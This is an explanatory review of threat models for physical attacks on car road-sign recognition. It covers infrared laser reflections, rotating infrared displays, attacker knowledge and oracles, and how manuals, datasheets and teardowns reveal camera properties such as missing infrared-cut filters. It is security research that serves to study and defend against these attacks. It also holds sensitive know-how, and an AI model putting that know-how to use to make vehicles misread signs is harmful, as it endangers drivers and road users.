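# What an outside attacker can know about a vehicle's cameras: threat models for physical attacks on road-sign recognition

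## How a car's camera reads a road sign, and what a threat model states

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is common car software that finds road signs in camera images and works out what they mean. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that at least 13 use a windshield camera for this purpose. For about a decade, researchers have looked for ways to make such software misread a sign by changing something in the street. Many of their papers refer to connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs), which drive themselves at least partly and exchange data over a network, though the term often includes ordinary cars with driver assistance.

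How worrying these attacks are depends a good deal on what a stranger at the roadside could know about the camera in a passing car. Some of this information is in published datasheets, and some changes from moment to moment inside the car.

### From the sign to the image

Light from the sign first passes through one or more lenses. Many cameras then have an infrared-cut filter, which stops near-infrared light, invisible to people, from reaching the image sensor. Human vision ends at a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, while typical car camera sensors respond up to about 1,000, according to *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary cameras need the filter to keep colours accurate. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues) explains that some carmakers leave it out because the camera then works better at night.

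The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive elements. Each element measures how much light arrives but not its colour, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of tiny colour filters over the grid. The usual mosaic repeats a block of one red, one blue and two green elements. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 77 papers on the security and robustness of this chain, notes that car cameras often have a variant with some clear elements. The colour filters let some infrared light through, so without an infrared-cut filter this light appears in the picture as a false colour, usually purple or magenta. Many sensors also have a rolling shutter, which exposes the image row by row, so a flickering light reaches some rows but not others and appears as stripes.

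These are all fixed properties, or camera specifications, as are resolution, field of view and frame rate. But most car cameras automatically adjust their exposure time, which is how long the sensor gathers light for one image. According to Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance cameras and chips, a long exposure brightens dark or distant objects but blurs moving ones, while a short exposure keeps moving objects sharp but loses detail in the dark. A short exposure can also fall between two pulses of an LED traffic light, so the light flickers on camera even though a driver sees it shine steadily. For a rotating light display that completes $f$ turns a second, Kühr and colleagues state that a camera records the whole pattern only if its exposure time satisfies $t_{exp} \ge 1/f$.

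When bright light hits the sensor, the camera repeatedly lowers its sensitivity and exposure until the image meets preset targets. Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues point out in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, an early experimental study, that headlights at night can lower the exposure so far that signs in the background disappear. Many high dynamic range (HDR) sensors add a further complication by merging several exposures of a scene into one image. Conventional exposure methods are also proprietary, according to *Neural Auto Exposure* (2021), a paper on learned exposure control for cars. A stranger may be able to look up the sensor, but the exposure when the car passes depends on the light at that moment and on the manufacturer's undisclosed rule.

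An image signal processor then turns the raw data into an ordinary picture. It fills in the two colours missing at each element and reduces the number of brightness levels. It may also remove noise, adjust tones, and crop and compress the picture. These steps differ between manufacturers, so two cars with the same sensor can produce somewhat different pictures of the same sign.

### From the image to the car's response

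TSR software has to find a sign and identify its type. In a single-stage design, one neural network does both: it returns a box around the sign, a label such as "stop", and a confidence score. In a two-stage design, a first network (the detector) looks for signs of any type and crops the picture around each one, and a second network (the classifier) identifies the type from the crop. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) says that the single-stage design needs less computation and the two-stage design is more accurate. The accuracy gap matters most when there are many types of sign. Sato and colleagues cite a dataset with 314 types, on which single-stage recognition did not perform acceptably, and conclude that it suits driver assistance that needs only a few signs. *Rogue Signs* (2018) already split the work between a geometric search for circles and a separate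 classifier, and discarded low-confidence results as false detections.

Wang and colleagues use "one-stage" and "two-stage" differently, to describe only the detector's inner workings, as does *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024). A car whose detector proposes regions, examines them and labels the signs itself would be two-stage in their sense but single-stage in the sense above.

What happens next depends on the car. At minimum, it shows the sign on the dashboard. Under the European Union's rules for intelligent speed assistance, the system may use cameras, map data and machine learning, but a real numerical speed sign should take precedence over any other information in the vehicle (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). A map that disagrees with the camera is therefore not automatically a safeguard. The system then prompts the driver through the accelerator or other feedback,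 and the European Commission stresses that the driver stays in full control of the speed. In more automated cars, planning software uses the labels and positions of detected objects to determine throttle, steering and braking.

Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly use spatial memorization between recognition and response. Once the car has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has passed that position. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, but to make a false sign register, an attacker needs to succeed only once. For example, suppose an attack works 90% of the time at each of ten such moments, independently. An attempt to hide a sign then succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, while an attempt to make a false sign register almost certainly succeeds. An attack success rate (ASR),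 the share of trials or images in which an attack has its intended effect, can mean very different things depending on whether researchers count single images or whole drives past the sign.

### Where an attack enters, and what it aims at

An attacker in the street can change the sign itself with stickers, paint or a printed poster over the whole face. The change stays on the sign, where anyone can find it, including road maintenance staff. The attacker can instead change how the sign is lit, with a projected pattern, a shadow or an infrared spot. Cao and colleagues call this "non-contact" and worry that the attacker can switch off the light afterwards and leave no evidence. The third option is to send light straight into the camera, to blind it or add something to the image. This usually means aiming at a small target on a moving car, and Sato and colleagues give that difficulty as a reason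 for lighting the sign instead.

Some attacks don't fit a single category. The infrared display of Kühr and colleagues hangs on the sign like a sticker but emits light. Zhu and colleagues combine a printed patch with sound that disturbs the camera's motion sensors, so the patch affects only a chosen car.

Researchers also sort attacks by the mistake the attacker wants to cause. A hiding attack makes a sign go undetected. An altering attack makes the software read it as another sign. An appearing attack makes the software detect a sign where there is none. The labels and abbreviations vary between papers. For example, "AA" stands for altering attack in *TPatch* but for appearing attack in the work of Wang and colleagues. An altering attack is untargeted if any wrong reading will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign. *Fooling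 the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) treats untargeted and targeted altering as separate goals, alongside hiding and appearing.

Let $x$ be the image of the untouched sign, $y$ its true label, $\delta$ the attacker's change to the image, and $F$ the recognition model. An untargeted attack succeeds when $F(x+\delta) \ne y$, and a targeted one when $F(x+\delta) = t$, where $t$ is the label the attacker chose. In a purely digital attack, the attacker sets $\delta$ pixel by pixel. At the roadside, the attacker controls only a sticker or a lamp, and the victim's lens, filter, exposure and image processing turn that into $\delta$, which is why knowledge of the camera matters. The image $x$ also changes as the car approaches, so the same sticker or lamp has to work at different distances, in different lighting and with motion blur.

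### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and abilities, and researchers judge an attack or a defence against it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates goals, capabilities and knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, while Zhu and colleagues treat knowledge as part of capability. Their attacker knows the architecture and parameters of recognition software similar to the victim's, can acquire a camera of the same model and use it to learn the exposure time, and can direct sound at the victim's car from a device on its surface, in a following vehicle or at the roadside. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the attack may not work as described outside the experiment.

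Threat models use a standard scale for how much an attacker knows about the software. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal parameters. *Rogue Signs* made this strong assumption, giving the attacker the recognition model's full architecture and weights. NIST defends the assumption mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker does not know the parameters. Gray-box attackers fall in between, for instance knowing the architecture but not the weights.

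"Black-box" can still mean very different levels of access. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, assume an oracle, a model that the attacker can query repeatedly, seeing its outputs but not its internals. Their attacker submits images and gets back probabilities, perhaps through a car's debug interface. Wang and colleagues assume much less access. Their attacker never queries the victim's model, but prepares the attack on a surrogate, a publicly available model that stands in for it, and relies on transfer, the success of an attack designed on one model against another. Being able to send thousands of queries to the victim's model gives the first attacker a large advantage over the second.

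The scale also doesn't cover what the attacker knows about the camera. An attacker could know every weight in the recognition model but not whether the camera has an infrared filter, or know about the filter but none of the weights. Petit and colleagues applied "black-box" to hardware as well, meaning that the attacker can read the technical specifications and datasheets but does not know how the device works inside.

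### Who the attacker is, and what "remote" means

In 2018 Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, in *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, tried to describe attackers on the whole of a car's perception, because they found earlier models too focused on networks or on sensors. They use five dimensions:

- Membership: an insider is an authenticated member of one of the vehicle's networks, and an outsider is not.
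- Motivation: a malicious attacker wants to do harm, and a rational one wants profit.
- Scope: a local attacker controls a few things in one place, such as an intersection, and an extended one controls many across a wide area.
- Method: an active attacker intervenes, and a passive one listens or watches.
- Goal: a direct attacker acts on the real target, and an indirect one reaches it through something else.

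Their table classifies someone who alters a road sign to fool a car's sensors as an outsider who is malicious, local, active and indirect. Someone who does the same thing "for fun" is classified as direct, because altering the sign was the only goal.

None of the five dimensions covers what the attacker knows. "Outsider" concerns network credentials only, so it could describe a passer-by with no information or an engineer who once worked on the same camera. In the road-sign studies, the term outside attacker usually has a narrower meaning, someone who has no access to the victim's car, its software or its data and can act only on the surroundings. Monteuuis and colleagues do note, however, that one of their attackers, the "In-vehicle Miner", eavesdrops on data inside a car and can learn things about the perception software that are valuable to people who attack sensors.

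Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, sort attackers by access instead. Physical access lets an attacker manipulate objects around the vehicle or interfere with exposed sensors. Remote access lets an attacker manipulate communicated data or signals. Privileged access lets an attacker modify stored data, model parameters, software or settings. They do not assume that one attacker has all three. They place camera attacks under physical access and say these require line of sight and a low level of skill, giving a printed patch as an example.

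Under that classification, a person who shines a light on a sign from across the road has physical access, but other authors call the same person a remote attacker. Petit and colleagues explain "externally" as "remotely", meaning that the attacker is outside the car. A page earlier, they use "remote exploitation" for other researchers' attacks on cars, including break-ins over Bluetooth and cellular radio. Sato and colleagues call their infrared-reflection attack remote, meaning that nobody touches the car. Kühr and colleagues also mean this, but they add that the attacker can operate the device on the sign from a distance.

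A remote physical attack changes what the camera records without touching the car. Network access is the ability to reach the car's computers or data through a wireless, cloud or in-vehicle connection. Either is possible without the other. For example, a person with a projector behind a hedge can carry out a remote physical attack without network access, while a mechanic who plugs a cable into the diagnostic port gets network access by working at the car itself.

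## The outside attacker of the infrared-reflection studies, assumption by assumption

Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues gave first results for an attack that shines an infrared laser on a road sign in *WIP*, a 2023 workshop paper. The team followed it in 2024 with a full conference paper, *Invisible Reflections*, in which they described the outside attacker at greater length than before and were franker about what the attacker needs.

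### How the light reaches the camera

The attacker points the laser at the sign, not at the car. The sign's slightly rough surface scatters the light in many directions, and some of it reaches the camera of an approaching car. People don't see the infrared light, and an infrared-cut filter blocks it, but a camera without the filter records a coloured spot on the sign, as if someone had stuck a patch there. The scattered laser waves interfere with one another, which gives the spot a grainy pattern of bright and dark points called speckle. The driver is unlikely to notice the spot, since cars generally don't display the images that their recognition software uses.

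How the spot looks in the image depends a good deal on the camera. Its colour varies with the sensor's response to infrared light and with the colour of the sign underneath. Its brightness also depends on the exposure at that moment. In the workshop paper, Sato and colleagues say they could not precisely control the pixel values the laser produced, because these depend on the sensor and the lens.

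### What the attacker has and lacks

Both papers describe an untargeted attack. In the conference paper, Sato and colleagues also count it as a success if the software misses the sign altogether. They give the attacker:

- Camera specifications. The attacker learns from datasheets and teardown reports (accounts by people who have taken a product apart) whether the camera has an infrared-cut filter, among other things.
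- A similar camera. The attacker already has one or buys one, and experiments with it to infer how the victim's camera behaves.
- A recognition model. The attacker knows which model the victim's car uses and has an oracle that returns labels and confidence scores.
- A basic understanding of optics, and a place at the roadside with a clear view of the sign.

The attacker does not have:

- the car's firmware, which is the software built into its computers
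- the images that the car's camera captures
- the camera's internal settings, such as exposure time
- the weights of the recognition model.

In the single-paragraph threat model from 2023, the attacker gets camera specifications from manuals and teardown documents, knows the basics of infrared light and optics, and has neither the firmware nor the captured images. In that paragraph, Sato and colleagues do not mention a similar camera, exposure settings or access to a recognition model.

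But their method still needed a model. To decide where to aim, they ran an optimisation program that tried many positions in simulation and looked for the one that most reduced the classifier's accuracy, which required running many images through the classifier. They also write that the attacker can compute patterns in advance "for each potential target vehicle", which is only possible with some version of each vehicle's recognition software. The oracle of 2024 had therefore been part of the method from the start, although the threat model had left it out.

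The attacker is supposed to look up whether the camera has an infrared filter, but the conference paper also notes that manufacturers seldom disclose such details. In their conference slides, Sato and colleagues report confirming that one commodity car has no infrared filter. Researchers can check this on a car they have access to, but an outsider who relies on documents may not find the answer.

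### What the attacker sets, looks up or guesses

Both papers describe each attack with a small set of variables. In 2023 the team sorted these into the victim's variables, the attacker's parameters and the scenario's parameters. In 2024 they kept two groups, "attack parameters" that the attacker controls and "scenario parameters" that the attacker does not. Neither list includes the camera's properties, so the table adds them and sorts everything by what an outside attacker could know.

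| Quantity | 2023 group | 2024 group | Position of an outside attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laser to sign, $d_{as}$ | Attacker | Attack | Sets it |
| Diameter of the spot, $D$ | Attacker | Attack | Sets it |
| Centre of the spot on the sign, $(x_b, y_b)$ | Attacker | Attack | Sets it |
| Laser power, $P_a$ (written $I_a$ in 2023) | Attacker and scenario | Attack | Sets it |
| Position of the sign | Scenario | Not listed | Can measure it on site |
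| Infrared-cut filter and type of sensor | Not listed | Not listed | Can look them up, if anyone has published them |
| Ambient light, $L$ | Scenario | Scenario | Can measure it in advance, but must guess it for the moment the car passes |
| Distance from camera to sign, $d_{vs}$ | Victim | Scenario | Must guess, within a range that the road sets |
| Distance from camera to laser, $d_{av}$ | Not listed | Scenario | Must guess, within a range that the road sets |
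| Exposure time | Not listed | Not listed | Must guess |

The conference paper turns the attack into a search over the spot's diameter, power and position:

$$\min_{D,\,P_a,\,x_b,\,y_b}\ \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathrm{EoT}(X_{ILR})}\left[\mathcal{L}(X,\theta)\right]$$

Here $X_{ILR}$ is a simulated picture of the sign with the infrared spot on it, $\theta$ is the recognition model's parameters, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's confidence in the correct label, which the attacker wants to lower. The search needs only a confidence score for each simulated picture, so the attacker can get by with an oracle that returns those scores and never has to read $\theta$.

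EoT stands for "expectation over transformation". The program makes many variants of the simulated picture, with added noise and altered brightness, rotation and shear, and looks for the spot that does best on average across them. This lets the attacker handle the quantities in the lower part of the table by preparing for a range of values, such as different car positions and lighting conditions, instead of finding out the exact ones.

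An attack prepared for one light level may work less well at another. Sato and colleagues prepared attacks for a room lit at 100 lux (lux measures how much light falls on a surface), then tested them at other levels between 50 and 300 lux. The attack on a speed limit sign worked at every level. The attack on a stop sign worked between 100 and 230 lux, but its success rate dropped sharply above that. The team attributes the drop to the spot contrasting less with a red sign than with a white one. How much a wrong guess about the light weakens the attack therefore depends on the sign. Changes in the camera's position also affected the attacks, with sideways changes having more effect than changes along the road.

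Exposure is even harder to prepare for, because it depends on the whole scene. In 2023 the team noticed that a different background behind the sign was enough to change the camera's exposure, though the best position for the spot stayed the same in that small indoor test.

To make the simulated picture $X_{ILR}$ realistic, the team first recorded how real infrared spots look on real signs. Under the threat model, the attacker does this with a camera similar to the victim's. In the experiments, the team used the same camera that it later attacked, often in the same place and light. The headline success rates therefore apply to an attacker whose substitute camera matches the victim's perfectly.

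### What the experiments found

In the 2023 tests, Sato and colleagues placed a camera three metres in front of real aluminium signs, indoors and under steady artificial light. They showed a stop sign to a classifier trained on European signs, and a 25 mph speed limit sign to one trained on American signs. They cut the signs out of the images by hand, so no detector had to find them. Both classifiers read every untouched sign correctly. With the optimised spot, both misread the sign in every image, an ASR of 100%. When the team aimed the laser at random positions, the ASR was 6.75% for the stop sign and 34% for the speed limit sign.

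These percentages come from small samples. For each sign, the 100% comes from 40 images, ten consecutive frames in front of each of four backgrounds. The random baseline used ten positions with the same backgrounds and number of frames, so 6.75% is 27 of 400 images. Because ten consecutive frames of a motionless scene are almost the same picture, the 100% result is closer to one well-chosen spot per sign that kept working when the background changed than to 40 separate successes.

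The comparison still shows how the attacker's knowledge affects the result. The laser, the camera and the signs were the same in both conditions, and only the aim differed. The attacker found the better aim by running simulated images through the model under attack. For the stop sign, that access raised the attack's success rate from less than half to 100%.

The conference paper's larger indoor test complicates this. Sato and colleagues tried eight combinations of sign and model, and the optimised attack succeeded 100% of the time on all of them. Random aiming succeeded between 0% and 20% of the time on the stop sign, but between 10% and 100% on the speed limit sign. (An appendix gives 20% or less for both signs, which contradicts the main results.) Against one detector, random aiming always worked on the speed limit sign, so knowing the model added nothing. Even without an attack, that detector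 scored only 18.3 out of 100 on mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and labels objects.

Outdoors, the team drove a car with a camera towards the signs from 12 metres away, at 5, 8 and 13 km/h, by day and by night. This time the ASR is the share of frames in which the attack succeeded, and it was at least 80.5% for every combination of speed, sign and classifier. The lowest figure came from the stop sign in daylight at the highest speed. Safety and the size of the test site kept the team from driving faster. A car covers 12 metres in a little over three seconds at 13 km/h and in less than one second at 50 km/h.

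An ASR of 80.5% also means that about a fifth of the frames are read correctly. A car with spatial memorization might need only a few correct frames to register the stop sign. That depends on how the car handles contradictory readings, which a count of frames doesn't show.

The attacker had much less control over which mistake the software made. The team measured this control with the simulation consistency rate (SCR), the share of real trials in which the model gives the same wrong answer that the attacker's simulation predicted. The SCR was high for the stop sign at night, but for the speed limit sign at night it was between 0% and 31%, even though the attack succeeded in nearly every frame. Sato and colleagues attribute this to unstable outdoor light and the models' sensitivity to speed limit signs. The result fits their choice of an untargeted goal, because an attacker who has to guess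 the light and the exposure can hope for a wrong reading but can't count on a particular one.

In the conference paper, the laser worked from as far as 25 metres from the sign in a stationary test with a speed limit sign, but in the driving tests it stood within three metres of the sign. The "day" tests took place at 982 lux, about the light of a heavily overcast day, and ordinary daylight is often ten times as bright. The team expects the attack to fail in strong sunshine unless the attacker uses a much more powerful laser, which they did not try for safety reasons.

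The team did not test the recognition system of any production car. Two of the four cameras were automotive models, but the software consisted of research models trained on public image datasets. In the outdoor tests, the team concentrated on the classifiers of two-stage designs. These experiments could not show whether a commercial system, with its own image processing and its own rules for accepting a sign, would make the same mistakes.

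### Where the oracle would come from

The conference paper describes the oracle in two ways that don't quite agree. It first states that the attacker knows the recognition model in the victim's car and "has black-box access to it as an oracle". The next sentence states that the attacker can see the results of "similar models" but cannot directly access the model in the victim's car. Under the first description, the attacker can test an attack on the actual target, whereas under the second, the attacker has only a surrogate and needs the attack to transfer. In most of the experiments, the team attacked the same model that had guided the attack, which matches the first description.

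Sato and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get an oracle by, for example, reverse-engineering the vehicle's communication, and they cite a 2021 study of lane detection, *Too Good to Be Safe*. That study, by Jing, Tang and colleagues, showed that small markings on the ground could mislead a Tesla in its automatic steering mode. Its threat model assumes the attacker has a car of the same model as the victim's, with the same lane-detection module.

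Jing and colleagues reverse-engineered the firmware of the car's driving computer, rather than eavesdropping on the car's communications, until they could feed altered camera images to the lane-detection module and collect the output. They still call the attack black-box because the attacker starts with no knowledge of the module and the search never uses its internals.

The infrared attack "does not require any firmware access", but the example of how to obtain one of the things it needs involves reverse-engineering firmware. The two statements are compatible if "firmware" in the first means the victim's firmware, and the attacker reverse-engineers the software of an identical car instead. This threat model is coherent, and security researchers do work this way.

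The attacker in the 2023 paper could be someone with a manual, a laser and some knowledge of optics, but one who follows the 2024 paper's example also needs a car of the right model and the ability to analyse closed software. Jing and colleagues, whose team included members of a commercial security laboratory, describe access to the lane-detection module as a separate challenge. They worked on one version of the software, and an attacker's oracle could go out of date when the manufacturer sends an update. They obtained pictures of detected lanes, but someone attacking sign recognition would have to find a different output that includes confidence scores.

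An attacker without such a car could prepare the attack on a public model and hope it transfers, though transfer in the team's own tests ranged from complete to none. A brighter spot can also replace some of the knowledge. When Sato and colleagues made the spot bright enough to overwhelm most of the pixels it covered, the attack succeeded against every classifier they tried. They conclude that an attacker with more power can succeed "independently of the tested model". That conclusion is slightly too strong, since they still optimised the size and position of the spot.

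Zimmer and colleagues, who project an infrared pattern over the whole sign, faced the same problem in 2025. They suggest that the attacker could use the debug interface or be an ordinary user who watches a car's dashboard to see how it reads a manipulated sign. Watching a dashboard is far easier than reverse-engineering, but it normally shows only the final result, and their search needs the probabilities behind it. They also argue that the patterns transfer well enough for the attacker to do without access to the victim's classifier.

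Their assumptions about the camera are close to those of the 2024 paper. The victim's camera must lack an infrared filter. They consider it infeasible for an attacker to get an approaching car's images in real time, so they conclude that a pattern should not be specific to one camera. They also drove faster than the earlier team. At 30 km/h, the attacks succeeded in 84% to 98% of frames, depending on which mistake the attacker intended. Like the earlier team, they used only open models and datasets. They reported the findings to car and camera manufacturers.

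### An attacker who mainly needs to know about the filter

In 2026 Kühr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows less about the camera. Their rotating display relies on persistence of vision, in which a few fast-moving lights merge into a solid shape if the eye or the camera gathers light for long enough. The attacker must know one specific thing about the car, whether its cameras lack an infrared-cut filter, and can learn this from public sources or from a reference camera. The attacker has to be present only to mount the display.

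The team photographed the same display with the same type of sensor, once without an infrared filter and once with one. Two classifiers misread every image taken without the filter and correctly read every image taken with it. An attacker who wrongly assumes that a camera has no filter would therefore fail, even if right about everything else.

The attacker still needs some recognition model to prepare with because, as in the 2023 laser tests, the hardware alone was not enough at close range. Kühr and colleagues simulated the display at many positions on the sign, ran the pictures through a model and counted the mistakes at each position. When they put the display at a position that had not done well in the simulation, it fooled the same two classifiers in no more than about 5% of frames at 5 and 10 metres, although it did better from farther away.

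They tested 12 models, two of which had guided the placement, at distances from 5 to 20 metres. One of those two misread the stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance, and the other in 41% to 100%. Most of the other ten models, which had played no part in the preparation, read the stop sign correctly in all or nearly all frames at 5 metres. At 15 and 20 metres, eight of the ten misread it in most or all frames, though one of those eight also made mistakes at these distances with the display switched off.

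An approaching car might therefore misread the sign from a distance and read it correctly only at the last moment. Kühr and colleagues saw the same pattern with a small display on a speed limit sign, and warn that such a late correction leaves little time to react. In a separate test, they drove towards a speed limit sign in an indoor car park at up to 10 km/h. Across five runs and seven classifiers, the share of misread frames ranged from 23% to 98%. They used a small embedded camera and tested no commercial vehicle, because driving systems differ so much between manufacturers that testing one car would reveal little about others.

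The 2024 laser paper lists exposure time among the things the attacker does not know, and here exposure time limits when the attack can work. In bright daylight the camera's exposures are far too short to cover a full turn of the display at any reasonable speed, so Kühr and colleagues restrict the attack to twilight and night. The attacker has to wait until the exposure is probably long enough but doesn't need to know its exact length.

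That guess can fail even at night. In tests with car headlights shining on a stop sign, one classifier misread a two-part pattern in every frame at 5 metres, but in only 0.2% of frames at 15 metres and 7% at 20 metres. The team attributes this to an exposure too short for the camera to capture the pattern accurately.

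## What manuals, datasheets and teardowns reveal about a camera

All the infrared studies expect the attacker to do some desk research before approaching a road sign. In *I Can See the Light* (2021), Wang, Yao and colleagues argued that an attacker "can easily get the camera specifications by browsing the internet" because carmakers announce their hardware suppliers for publicity.

Anyone can find the field of view of many car cameras in a few minutes, but other properties, such as the infrared-cut filter, appear in almost no public document.

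### Manuals, repair documents and filings

Owner's manuals are free on most carmakers' websites. They typically show where the camera is, so that owners can keep the glass in front of it clean, and warn that sign recognition may fail in fog or low sun. They are reliable on these points but rarely list resolution, frame rate or shutter type. In their survey of US car brands, Wang and colleagues used manuals and websites only to find out whether a brand had a sign-reading camera. Sato and colleagues' 2024 paper cites an owner's manual, but only for the driver's duty to stay alert.

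Carmakers' press pages sometimes give more detail. Audi's *Assistance systems*, a page about an earlier generation of the A8 saloon, says the video camera is on the rear-view mirror, covers a 40-degree angle and has a range of about 60 metres.

Repair documents are more exact about position. A workshop usually has to realign the camera after replacing a windscreen, and the calibration instructions explain where to put target boards relative to the car but contain little about the optics. Carmakers sell this information to independent workshops, often by subscription, and European Union law requires them to offer it.

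The US road safety regulator hosts some service documents that anyone can read for free. One is a training manual in which Audi explains the driver-assistance systems of the 2019 A8. According to the manual, one central control module replaces several older ones, and the front camera and four surround-view cameras plug directly into it. The regulator also hosts a manual on the car's electrics, in which Audi (2018) reserves the right to make changes without notice. A body-repair course by Audi (2020) similarly warns that it reflects the latest information at the time of printing. Because these documents come from the manufacturer, they are about as trustworthy as public sources get, but Audi wrote them for mechanics, who don't need to know how a sensor responds to infrared light.

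Other regulatory filings are less useful. Radio regulators publish photographs of the insides of some devices, but mainly those that transmit radio signals, such as car radars, and an ordinary camera doesn't.

### Supplier pages and sensor datasheets

Most carmakers buy their cameras from specialist suppliers, which publish product pages. A typical one, ZF's *Smart Camera 3.5*, describes a single-lens camera with a 52-degree field of view and 1.3 megapixels, and lists traffic sign recognition among the functions it supports. Such pages are free and probably accurate about the product, but it is difficult to work out which product a particular car has. Bosch's data sheet *Camera heads* gives example fields of view from 30 to 190 degrees and two resolutions with different colour-filter mosaics, so knowing only that a car has a Bosch camera reveals little about its images. The data sheet also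 has headings for pixel size, interfaces, connector and housing, but none for an infrared filter.

The image sensor inside the camera has its own datasheet, usually from a different company. It gives the resolution, maximum frame rate, shutter type and often a curve of the sensor's sensitivity at each wavelength. Short versions are often free, but manufacturers commonly give the full datasheets for automotive sensors only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. For the four cameras in their experiments, Sato and colleagues cite a datasheet on a distributor's website, a manufacturer's flyer and several product pages. Even though they had the cameras, they could not fill in every property, and their comparison gives neither the sensor nor the lens of the consumer webcam.

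An attacker also can't tell from a sensor datasheet whether a camera blocks infrared light. The filter is normally a coated piece of glass in front of the sensor, and a camera maker can use the same sensor with or without it. An "automotive" label isn't enough to tell either, since Sato and colleagues used two automotive cameras and had to remove the infrared filter from one of them before they could attack it.

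Documents reveal even less about exposure and image processing. A datasheet gives the range of exposure times a sensor allows, but the time used depends on the camera's software. In their 2024 survey of the image-processing chain, Kühr and colleagues note that exposure control can run on the sensor or in software later in the chain, so an outsider may not know which component sets the exposure or what rule it follows. They also found so little detailed information about the processing steps inside sensors that they treated attacks on those steps as attacks on the separate image processor.

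Suppliers describe in broad terms how their cameras interpret a scene. Bosch's *Features and functionality of the multi purpose camera generation 3* describes three methods that run side by side: programmed rules for recognising familiar objects, an analysis of how points move between images, and machine learning. An attacker can't work out from this how bright or noisy a sign will look in the image.

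### What the cited teardowns contain

Teardown companies identify a product's components and estimate what they cost. Their customers are mostly the manufacturer's competitors. TechInsights' *Automotive Subscriptions* lists carmakers, their suppliers, chip companies and laser-scanner makers as clients. The free summaries advertise the full reports, so they contain plenty of information about chips and costs but little about lenses.

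Sato and colleagues assume that an attacker can look up the camera's specifications, "such as the presence of the IR filter", and cite teardowns of a BMW 320i and an Audi A8 as support.

According to the public overview of MarkLines' *BMW 320i Teardown* (2020), the car has 12 cameras and sensors, including a three-lens ZF camera in the upper part of the windscreen. The overview gives no resolution, field of view or filter. Readers who register, which is free for a limited time, can also read a chapter on the configuration of the cameras and sensors.

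Even the overview helps an attacker, because it names the supplier. In a report on the launch of ZF's S-Cam4 family, the trade journalist Verpraet describes a triple camera with a telephoto lens for distant objects and a fish-eye lens for near ones. If that is the camera in the BMW, an attacker knows that its lenses have quite different fields of view, but not which of them the sign recognition uses.

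Other coverage of the same BMW is also uneven. *The cabin system architecture of the BMW 3 Series*, by Astroys, describes the cabin electronics supplier by supplier, down to the four infrared emitters in the sensor that recognises the driver's hand gestures. An article about gesture recognition explains the infrared light because the feature relies on it. How a windscreen camera handles infrared light is an optical detail that few people outside engineering would ask about.

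The Audi teardown is mostly about processors and cost rather than cameras. In *Under the hood*, Yoshida and Di Paolo Emilio report on an analysis by System Plus Consulting and ask why automated driving turned out to be so hard and expensive. System Plus estimated that the A8's central driver-assistance controller cost $290, with semiconductors making up 60% of that. Yoshida and Di Paolo Emilio also describe carmakers' shock at chip companies' 50% margins. Electrek's *Audi gives up plan for hands-off autonomy for next A8*, a news story about the same teardown, has the same focus.

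A second company, IHS, took the same controller apart. Its overview, Electronics360's *Teardown* (2019), lists the processors, the memory and the chip that receives data over the car's fast serial links. It puts the total manufacturing cost at $365.75, about a quarter more than the System Plus figure. The two companies may have counted different things, but such numbers are best treated as estimates.

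The overview by IHS lists no image sensor, lens or filter because, according to Audi's training manual, the front camera is a separate part that plugs into the controller. Someone who takes the controller apart can learn a lot about how the A8 processes images but nothing about the camera's lens or filter.

The two citations support part of the assumption, since they show that companies take such cars apart and publish the names of suppliers and chips. The openly published material does not support the example that Sato and colleagues chose, the infrared filter. A full report on the camera itself could, since anyone who dismantles a lens can test its filter, but the attacker would need to find and probably buy a report on exactly the right camera.

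More recent camera teardowns are closer to what an attacker would want. TechInsights' *Magna Gen 5 Camera from a 2024 Volkswagen Passat Deep Dive Teardown* (2025) gives a field of view of 120 degrees horizontally and 48 degrees vertically, and an obstacle detection range of more than 160 metres. It lists the resolution as eight megapixels but marks this "not verified", which suggests TechInsights took the number from elsewhere rather than measuring it.

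TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Bosch Multi Purpose Camera 3* covers the windscreen camera of a Land Rover. It names the image sensor, so a reader can look up the resolution and shutter type. It also describes the unit as a night-vision camera that projects a thermal image of the road onto the instrument panel. That description is almost certainly wrong, because thermal imaging needs a different kind of sensor from the one named, and it would badly mislead a reader who wanted to know how the camera handles infrared light.

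### Patents, datasets, open projects and used parts

Patents are free and technically detailed, but they seldom show which cars use the inventions they describe. Companies also patent designs they never build. Sato and colleagues cite one camera patent, Bryce Bayer's 1976 patent on the mosaic of colour filters. It explains a principle behind most colour cameras, but an attacker would still have to find out which variant of the mosaic a given car's camera uses.

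Public driving datasets often document their cameras better than any carmaker does. KITTI, a widely used German dataset that is free to download, includes calibration files that give each camera's focal length and position. But KITTI's researchers bought these cameras and mounted them on the roof of a Volkswagen Passat themselves, so the files contain nothing about the camera behind the windscreen of anyone else's Passat. Mapillary's traffic-sign dataset, on which Sato and colleagues trained one of their detectors, is limited in a different way because its pictures come from many contributors with many kinds of camera.

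Open-source projects have the same drawback, though less so for their own users. The documentation for Apollo, Baidu's open driving platform, names suitable cameras, and Sato and colleagues used one of them for most of their tests. Openpilot, a driver-assistance program that people can add to an ordinary car, runs on a separate device with its own cameras. Its published code includes the rule for controlling exposure, which carmakers keep secret for their own systems, but very few cars on the road have the device.

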